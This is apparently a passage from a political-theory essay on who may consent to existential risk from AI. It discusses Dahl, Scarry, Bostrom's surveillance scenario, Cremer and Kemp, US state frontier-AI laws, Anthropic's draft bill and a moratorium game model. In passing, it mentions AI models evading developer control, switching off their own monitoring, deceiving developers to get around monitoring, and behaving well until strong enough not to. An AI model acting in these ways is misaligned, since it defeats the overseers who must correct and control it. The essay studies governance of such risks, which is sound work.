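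Dahl argued that people should be free to make political mistakes because they learn from them. This argument applies poorly to existential risk, since people can learn from a bad tax policy but not from extinction. His comparison of worst cases is more convincing. He held that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people but an imperfect authoritarian government is an abomination, and he thought the twentieth century had supplied plenty of evidence for this.

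### Scarry and the loss of consent

Dahl was mainly concerned with who should decide, while Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, asks what happens to a country when almost nobody has to agree to a war. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) sets out the argument of her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. The American constitution restrains war in two ways, because Congress has to declare it and the population then has to fight it. Scarry thinks soldiers have always used their power to refuse. About 250,000 Confederate soldiers deserted in the American Civil War, and Churchill complained after the First World War that the soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia.

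Nuclear weapons remove both brakes. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. She counts nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using them or came close to nuclear war. At the time, the public knew only about the Cuban missile crisis, and it learned of the others decades later. Scarry wants presidents to report such occasions every year, Congress to insist on its power to declare war, and all nuclear states to get rid of the weapons.

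She also blames the bomb for the decline of Congress, but this argument is less convincing. Congress did not declare war in Korea or Vietnam, though both wars lasted for years and depended on conscripts. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) makes a similar objection to the historian Garry Wills. Even if nobody had used the bomb in 1945, the memory of Pearl Harbor and the rivalry with the Soviet Union might have concentrated power in the presidency.

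*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (Sterre van Buuren, 2025) separates what nuclear weapons make unavoidable from what governments have chosen. One person needs sole control only if a country must be able to retaliate within minutes. A first strike is much less urgent: in 1985, the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is enough time to consult some legislators. India plans to retaliate only after a delay. Much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons is also a choice, and American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

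Other limits come from the weapons themselves. A nuclear war would move too fast for citizens to withdraw their consent, and it might destroy the courts and elections through which they would hold anyone responsible. It would also kill people in countries that had no say. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that governments could make their nuclear policy far more democratic than it is.

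### How far the parallel with AI holds

If the worst fears about AI are right, a few people at AI companies, like those in nuclear governments, are making decisions that could kill everyone, on technical grounds that most people can't assess. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O’Sullivan accuses the industry of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and itself as the only group that can keep humanity safe from it, which is an implicit claim to guardianship.

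The companies' position is worse in another respect. American voters choose the president and Congress approves the budget for the weapons, so some authority has at least been delegated, whereas nobody elected the head of an AI company. But a government can regulate, inspect or close a company, so the company's power is easier to recover than a guardian's, at least for now.

Speed is a much weaker excuse for excluding the public from decisions about AI than from decisions about nuclear weapons. Companies spend months preparing and training a frontier model, and they aren't responding to a missile that will land in minutes. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days, longer than the United States expected to have for deciding about a first strike. A model that escaped could act very quickly, so someone needs standing authority to switch it off. That is a reason to delegate a narrow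 power in advance, but it doesn't justify letting the same few people decide whether to build the model.

Scarry's second brake has a partial equivalent in AI development, because a laboratory depends on engineers and on suppliers of chips and electricity, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. But a few thousand well-paid employees are a poor substitute for a conscript army drawn from the whole population, and their refusal will matter less as AI does more of the research.

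The comparison between an AI company and a president who orders a nuclear strike is weakest on the danger itself. Everyone agrees that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but experts disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. A company can therefore honestly believe that its AI will help people, while the president knows that the strike will kill them. The company's belief still doesn't give it the right to settle the disagreement for everyone else.

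### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A government that took extreme threats seriously might do more damage to democracy than the companies. Nick Bostrom describes what this could involve in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

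Nuclear weapons are a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppose anyone could instead make a nuclear weapon from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal, and they could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would work it out. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

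The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes;
- states have no reliable way of solving global problems together when their vital interests conflict;
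- people and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | Example | What might protect against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Constant surveillance, with global enforcement if some states refuse |
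| Powerful states gain by striking first | A weapon that destroys the enemy's arsenal safely | A global authority that can restrain states |
| Many people profit from small harms that add up | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Global enforcement of environmental rules |
| A well-meant experiment has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that goes catastrophically wrong | More caution, if less careful people don't repeat the experiment |

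Persuading people to be less destructive would do little to reduce the risk from home-made bombs. Suppose it would take somewhere between one and a million willing people to devastate civilisation, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. The range spans six factors of ten, and halving the number of willing people covers about a third of one of them. That lowers the risk by about five percentage points, close to Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10%.

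Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, governments might have to build the system beforehand. If a democracy refused to join because its constitution protects privacy, other countries would have reason to object. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the arrangement on everyone else.

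Bostrom does not say whether the world should do this. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves most of the arguments against surveillance and global government out of the paper, though he calls them weighty. He warns that a standby system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government could end political progress if the wrong people captured it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system might reduce the danger. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as supervising biological laboratories more closely and slowing the development of the most dangerous technologies.

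Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from an event that only just met this standard. If nobody could ever overthrow a worldwide surveillance state, someone who accepted one to prevent such an event could be exchanging a terrible but temporary loss for a permanent one.

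The hypothesis is also a weaker argument for using mass surveillance to control AI than it may seem. Bostrom's example of an AI vulnerability is a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or let a less careful rival overtake it. Such a race would involve a few powerful organisations, so inspecting their data centres would help far more than putting a camera on every citizen. That could change if individuals could afford to build the most dangerous systems, which is a good reason to deal with the companies first.

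### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp take Bostrom's paper as a warning about the whole field. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a *techno-utopian approach* has dominated existential risk studies. This approach combines a wish to move beyond human biology, the utilitarian view that more happy lives make a better world, and a strong form of longtermism. On Bostrom's early definition, even a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years would count as an existential catastrophe if its technology stopped advancing, which most people would probably find very strange.

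Cremer and Kemp point out that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the field's money comes from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view can be true, but they object to letting a small group with such a view advise governments on which risks everyone should run.

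They most fear what they call the *Stomp Reflex*, in which governments respond to danger with emergency powers that strengthen the people already in charge. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions supported a surveillance system that outlasted the crisis. One study they cite found that governments with more emergency powers available suffered more deaths in natural disasters, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and badly governed countries may have both more emergency powers and more deaths. The historical examples, from Rome to the Weimar Republic, are better evidence that temporary powers can become permanent.

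Cremer and Kemp are less fair to Bostrom. They take mass surveillance to be his "preferred solution", though he explicitly declines to recommend it overall. But they have a point about how people use such papers. A would-be autocrat can leave out the caveats and quote Bostrom's "Policy Implications" box, where he writes that a general defence against black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

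They want researchers to treat how an extinction might happen and why it would be bad as separate questions. They also want a more varied field, and citizens' assemblies to examine its recommendations before a wider public approves them. Their reasons are that the future of humanity is everyone's business, that diverse groups reason better, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill them.

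The second reason rests partly on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of individually better ones. The result comes from a model in which everyone recognises a better answer once somebody proposes it, but nobody can check an answer about extinction this way. Citizens' assemblies may still be valuable for Dahl's reason, which is that citizens should decide because they have to live with the decision. This doesn't require them to be good forecasters.

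The third reason is too optimistic. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by a huge majority. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and he may well be right. Democratic approval therefore can't be the only safeguard. Citizens also need courts that can protect unpopular people, and laws that make the government's new powers expire unless legislators renew them once the fear has passed.

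### Security for whom

In *Existential security*, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) examine what happens when people describe extinction as a security problem. They respond to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who wanted governments to protect humanity as they now protect the nation. Sears drew on *securitisation* theory, according to which calling something a threat to survival moves it out of ordinary politics and justifies exceptional measures.

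Hobson and Corry worry first about the word "humanity". Powerful states have often claimed to act for humanity or civilisation while excluding many people from both. This matters less for extinction, which would kill everyone however humanity is defined, than for the measures taken to prevent it. For example, a treaty might let three countries train advanced AI and forbid all others to do so. Its drafters could say that it protected humanity, but the three countries would gain most of the power.

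Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct, like an army at the border, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. A government can tell when a war is over, but it can never say that the emergency has ended if it is guarding against the possibility that someone, somewhere, might train a dangerous model. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy.

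They raise this as a danger but don't show that it has happened. Whether it happens depends largely on what governments do after calling a risk "existential". A country that calls AI an existential risk and then requires companies to report accidents has hardly suspended politics. Securitisation theory is most useful as a warning to look at the measures, since a government could use the same speech about human survival to introduce a public inquiry or a secret police force.

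### What staying away would achieve

Some theorists may decide to avoid the subject so as not to lend respectability to dangerous powers. This would leave it to the AI companies, security agencies and forecasters already working on it. Companies would define acceptable risk for themselves, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework. Security agencies would ask for secrecy. Forecasters could estimate how likely a disaster was, but, as Dahl showed, a country can't decide which gamble to take from probabilities alone.

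Theorists of legitimacy have long asked who may declare an emergency, what evidence they must show, which rights nobody may suspend and who can end it. Dahl's distinction supplies a fairly good test. A government order that a company stop training a model passes, because a court can overturn the order, a later government can lift it, and voters can replace the ministers who gave it. A worldwide system of compulsory cameras fails, because people who wanted to remove it would have to organise in front of the cameras.

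Careful rules may make emergency powers look more acceptable than they are. Van Buuren's work suggests a reply. For decades, officials treated one-person control and extreme secrecy as unavoidable consequences of nuclear weapons, and it took detailed argument to show that many of these arrangements were choices. The same kind of argument is needed when a government or company says that AI leaves no time for consultation.

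### Who agreed to the risk

Private companies are currently creating the risk from AI, though critics of emergency power usually have governments in mind. The heads of several of these companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies went on building more capable systems. People who use a chatbot have not consented to this risk, or at least have not consented for anyone else.

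AI companies can't ask every person to consent to a risk of extinction, because a single refusal among eight billion people would stop them. Drivers and power station operators also put people at risk without asking each of them. We accept this partly because legislators set limits beforehand and victims can sue afterwards. After an extinction nobody would be left to sue, so any meaningful consent must come before the risk is taken.

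It is less clear who should give it. Van Buuren discusses two principles. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whom a decision affects has a say, while under the *all-subjected principle*, only people whom a state coerces have one. The two principles lead to the same answer for nuclear weapons, since a nuclear threat coerces people in other countries as well as endangering them. They lead to different answers for AI, because an American company that trains a dangerous model endangers people in Kenya but doesn't coerce them. Those people would have no say under the all-subjected principle.

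The first principle seems better suited to a risk of death, although it needs some limit, because almost every large decision affects somebody abroad. Limiting it to grave and irreversible harms would still cover existential risk. Even a law passed by Congress would then give only incomplete consent, since Americans are about 4% of the people at risk, but it would be a great improvement on the consent of a company's board.

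Companies can reply that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, similarly feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. The reply may justify staying in a race for a while, but it doesn't mean that the people a company endangers have consented. It is also a better argument for a common rule than for letting each company decide.

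### How far the objection reaches

The fear of emergency power is a strong objection to permanent surveillance, secret decisions and rule by experts, but a weak one to a duty to publish safety tests or a public vote on whether companies may train a certain kind of system. In some cases this fear supports more action on existential risk, since a government that ignores AI leaves the most important decisions to unelected people.

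The objection also doesn't show that political theorists should leave existential risk alone, because anyone who makes it is already doing political theory about that subject. Cremer and Kemp ask who may choose risks for humanity, and Hobson and Corry ask who may speak for it. Someone who rejects Bostrom's surveillance cameras because nobody could ever take them down is warning against a permanent loss of control, which is itself an existential risk.

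Cremer and Kemp's complaint about money does affect who should do this work. A theorist whose job depends on an AI company or a defence ministry will find it hard to say in public that their funder has claimed too much power.

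## What each view asks institutions to do

Theorists who disagree about how likely extinction is can still support the same law. The table sorts nine measures into those justified by foreseeable change alone and those that require a concern with existential risk.

| Measure | Who has reason to support it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both views | Officials can learn from fraud and hacking as well as from a model that escapes |
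| Independent audits | Both views | The public can't check a company's claims about bias or about containment |
| Whistleblower protection | Both views | Employees often see a hidden problem first |
| Public expertise | Both views | Governments buy AI as well as regulate it |
| Foresight bodies | Both views | Somebody has to look for likely changes before anyone can prepare for them |
| Representation of future generations | Both views | Debt and climate change already burden people who can't vote |
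| Licences to train frontier models | Mainly existential risk | Rules on how people use AI can deal with most ordinary harms |
| Power to block a model before release | Mainly existential risk | A government can usually withdraw a merely harmful model later |
| Moratorium | Almost only existential risk | It gives up the benefits of every new model, including the safe ones |

People can support the same measure, such as incident reporting, for different purposes. Someone worried about welfare algorithms wants companies to report a fault that wrongly stopped 500 people's payments, while someone worried about extinction wants a report when a model switches off its own monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. An agency with ten investigators can't follow up every report, so its managers will face the same argument about priorities.

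Some of these institutions already exist. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but can't overrule them. That power is weak, but a stronger one would let an unelected official overrule voters on behalf of future generations, whom nobody can consult.

Either view can sometimes justify blocking a model's release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back, so even a theorist worried only about fraud might want someone to check the model first.

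### Resilience and its limits

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (May 2023) made an early case for institutions that both reduce existing risks and leave people better able to deal with new ones as they learn more. They expected reckless or malicious people using AI to cause the feared harms long before a rogue AI could. They also doubted that a society that neglected its present AI risks would cope with future ones. They supported precautions against risks that had not yet appeared, and didn't ask anyone to ignore the worst case.

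According to the essay, most people worried about extinction believe that runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance nobody can anticipate. That belief is much harder to take for granted now, but the advice doesn't depend on it. A government that can inspect a company and understand what it finds is better prepared whenever the danger comes.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor turned this advice into a general policy of *resilience*, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody prevented. Governments have to build it beforehand, for example by protecting a free press, hiring technical experts, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think nonproliferation would be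 hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. If everyone depended on the same three companies, one flaw could affect them all.

The obvious objection is that nobody can recover from extinction. Suppose a country suffers ten serious AI failures in a decade, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction. Better backups, hospitals and courts might cut the damage from the survivable failures by four-fifths, but the chance of extinction would stay at nearly 10%. Halving the number of failures would reduce it to about 5%.

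This objection applies to some existential risks much more than others. Stocks of protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic from causing a collapse, and strong courts are probably the best defence against gradual disempowerment. Neither would help much against a superintelligent system that had already escaped control.

Defenders of resilience can reply that smaller failures will come first and teach people what to fix, but Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, give reasons not to rely on this. A minor accident may look like a glitch that engineers can fix, and a very bad one may come too late for anyone to respond. A system may also give no warning if it behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. The incidents of 2026 show that some systems misbehave early, but the most dangerous one might not. So resilience is a good policy for most of what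 AI will do, but it can't replace the power to stop a dangerous system before its first serious failure.

### What three states have enacted

Three American states have now legislated on catastrophic risk from AI. The Illinois law's sponsor in the state senate, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Some politicians still consider the subject too speculative for law. A leaked draft of an executive order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, described California's SB 53 as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk.

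California acted first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, as a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed the year before. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

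- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

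New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same definition and much the same duties. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
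| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Much of what worries theorists of foreseeable change falls below these thresholds. Biased policing doesn't count, nor does an accident that kills forty people and does little damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate cyberattacks that cost $2 million each don't count, even though they cost $2 billion in total. Gradual disempowerment may never involve an incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a president who found a legal way to replace officials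 with obedient machines.

Extinction easily meets the laws' threshold of 50 deaths, but a company's duties are the same whether its model might kill sixty people or everyone. The first fine can't exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be fined, and nobody could collect it after extinction.

The reporting rules also leave out many near misses, the events from which officials could learn with the least harm. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of hacking ability and injured nobody, might well not have qualified.

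Illinois's audits are a real improvement, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company has done what the act and its own framework require, so a company with a lax framework could pass. Citizens won't see much of the evidence, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. This may be necessary to keep dangerous details secret, but it makes it hard for voters to judge a risk they are supposed to have accepted.

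None of the three laws expressly lets an official stop a model because it is too dangerous. The New York legislature's first version of its act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law and removed the prohibition before it took effect. Companies must still file a statement with the state before they operate a frontier model there, but this is closer to registration than to a licence, because the act doesn't say officials may refuse the statement on safety grounds.

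Legislators have therefore accepted the measures that both views support and mostly avoided those whose justification depends on existential risk. This isn't surprising, since a duty to disclose can produce the evidence that its critics say is missing, whereas a prohibition needs that evidence from the start.

### How to prove a harm nobody has seen

In June 2026 the federal government showed how it could stop a model without such a law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department order that used export controls to make Anthropic seek approval before foreign nationals could use its two newest models. Anthropic then blocked access for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objected that the government had not publicly explained the order. Two other critics, quoted in R Street Institute's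 *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, feared that arbitrary orders would make companies slow to release useful models. Their criticism is fair however dangerous the models were, because nobody can contest reasons that officials do not disclose.

That October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The amounts of harm required match California's, and the harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

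Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

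Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on security and containment failures. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

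After the June order, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge between itself and the government. But the draft deals with arbitrary power by making justified power very hard to use. How hard it should be depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm if officials wrongly allow it, and *C* the cost if they wrongly block it. If blocking the model would prevent the harm, it has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

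*p > C / (C + H)*

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is the right standard when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If delaying a safe model by three months would cost $10 billion and releasing a dangerous one would do $1 trillion of damage, officials should order the delay once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. For a permanent block that cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 50%. Calvin's objection fits the formula, because a court that considered the cost of intervening (*C*) but not the harm from a dangerous model (*H*) could not calculate the threshold.

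The formula is unworkable for extinction. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each and the delay again costs $10 billion, the threshold is about one in eight million. No court could tell whether a model's danger was above or below that, and a government could use such a low threshold to block almost anything it disliked.

Officials should instead have to prove something they can observe. A legislature could decide in advance that the government may halt a model for thirty days if it has broken out of a test environment, or if it has reached a capability level the law defines as critical and the company can't show that its safeguards work. A judge could check those facts without estimating the chance of extinction. Officials would need better evidence to extend the order, and only legislators could stop a whole class of models for years. A mistaken short order does little harm,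 which justifies a lower standard of proof, but a short order prevents harm only if someone uses the time to test or fix the model.

Part of the burden of proof would then fall on the developer, as it does on a company that wants to sell a new drug. The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial can reveal harm in a few hundred patients, while no trial can safely reveal whether an AI system would take over the world. If nobody can prove that a new model is safe, demanding full proof amounts to a ban. So the law should specify which tests are enough for now and let regulators change them as they learn more. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set any such standards.

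Requiring harm to be "imminent" also works poorly for this kind of harm. Suppose a company plans to publish its model's weights tomorrow, and criminals would need two years to turn them into a weapon. Officials would have to act before the weights are published, even though the harm is two years away. A better test is whether officials could still prevent the harm if they waited for more evidence. Requiring imminence does protect companies from vague fears and political grudges, but so do the requirements to give reasons and persuade a judge.

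On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The groups may have chosen these more general laws because only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53.

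The leaders' warnings suggest that their companies knew of a possible danger, but they don't show that the danger is real or how large it is. They are still embarrassing for a company that now calls them exaggerated, because it has to explain why it made them. Lazar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, writing that industry leaders who really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres immediately.

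Even a judge who believed the warnings would have trouble with the remedy. An order against five American companies would not bind their foreign rivals. The judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced and what conditions would let the companies start again, after hearing mainly from the two sides in one case. Higher courts could reverse the order, so it would pass Dahl's test for delegated power. But these choices belong to a legislature, and the suit suggests that none has made them.

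### Whether rivals could agree to stop

A moratorium is the hardest measure to defend because it would stop safe models along with dangerous ones and could fail if a single capable developer ignored it. Risse couldn't decide whether to call for one and assumed geopolitical rivalry would keep development going anyway.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes that assumption without expecting governments to become more generous. The usual argument treats the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both countries would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. The Chair replies that, whereas a nuclear bomb that works as designed harms its target, a superintelligence that escapes control also harms the country that built it. If a government considers that harm bad enough, racing is no longer in its interest.

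In a simplified example with invented numbers, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to its rival. Two countries that both race are equally likely to win, and any race has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control that hurts both equally. The table gives the expected result for one country.

| What happens | If losing control costs 5 | If losing control costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
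| This country races alone | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Only its rival races | −1.4 | −2.9 |

At a cost of 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up worse off than if both had paused. At a cost of 20, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Keeping an agreement to pause then requires no sacrifice, but each country has to be confident that the other is keeping it. If a race between two countries also made both careless and raised the chance of losing control to 30%, the result when both race would fall to −6. A country should then pause even if its rival races.

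With these numbers, the change comes when losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of losing control were 1% instead of 10%, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad. So whether rivalry makes a moratorium impossible depends partly on the probability of losing control, which is where the dispute began. The Chair thinks governments are coming to see the danger as greater, but accepts that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more from racing. It also accepts that problems with trust and verification could prevent a moratorium that both sides wanted.

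The argument's main weakness is that it treats each country as a single person. A president or a company's owners might gain a great deal from winning, while everyone would share the harm from losing control. The argument still shows that Risse shouldn't take continued development as given. Rivalry makes an agreement difficult, but how difficult depends on what governments believe and what inspectors can check, and people can change both.

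Even a moratorium in every country's interest would need public support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will create it, but think mass unemployment might. Unions have members in many countries, and workers who lose their jobs to AI can't dismiss the loss as a technical glitch. A ban on frontier research to protect jobs would also protect against extinction. If businesses adopt AI slowly, though, dangerous models could arrive well before the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for such models only if earlier ones have made money by replacing workers, which is plausible but far from certain.

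They also suggest that people who want a ban might at first support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, so that workers become angry enough to act. They grant that this is ethically dubious, and that the unrest could help authoritarians or make war more likely. They accept that the plan would undermine itself if it became public, and leave open whether its supporters could coordinate in secret. For a political theorist, this need for secrecy should be close to a decisive objection. Citizens can't consent to a policy whose success depends on hiding its purpose from them, and unions would have good reason to stop supporting a ban once they learned that some of its supporters had helped put their members out of work.

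Lazar and colleagues suggested a more honest first question, which is whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building such systems at all. If none does, a government has a reason to seek a moratorium, and that reason doesn't depend on any expert's estimate. The government would still have to specify which training runs the moratorium covers, who may inspect the data centres, when it expires, and what evidence would end it early. Theorists and lawyers can work on those terms now, even if Risse is right that no rival would sign them this year. After a serious accident, all governments might be willing to sign, but perhaps only for a few weeks.
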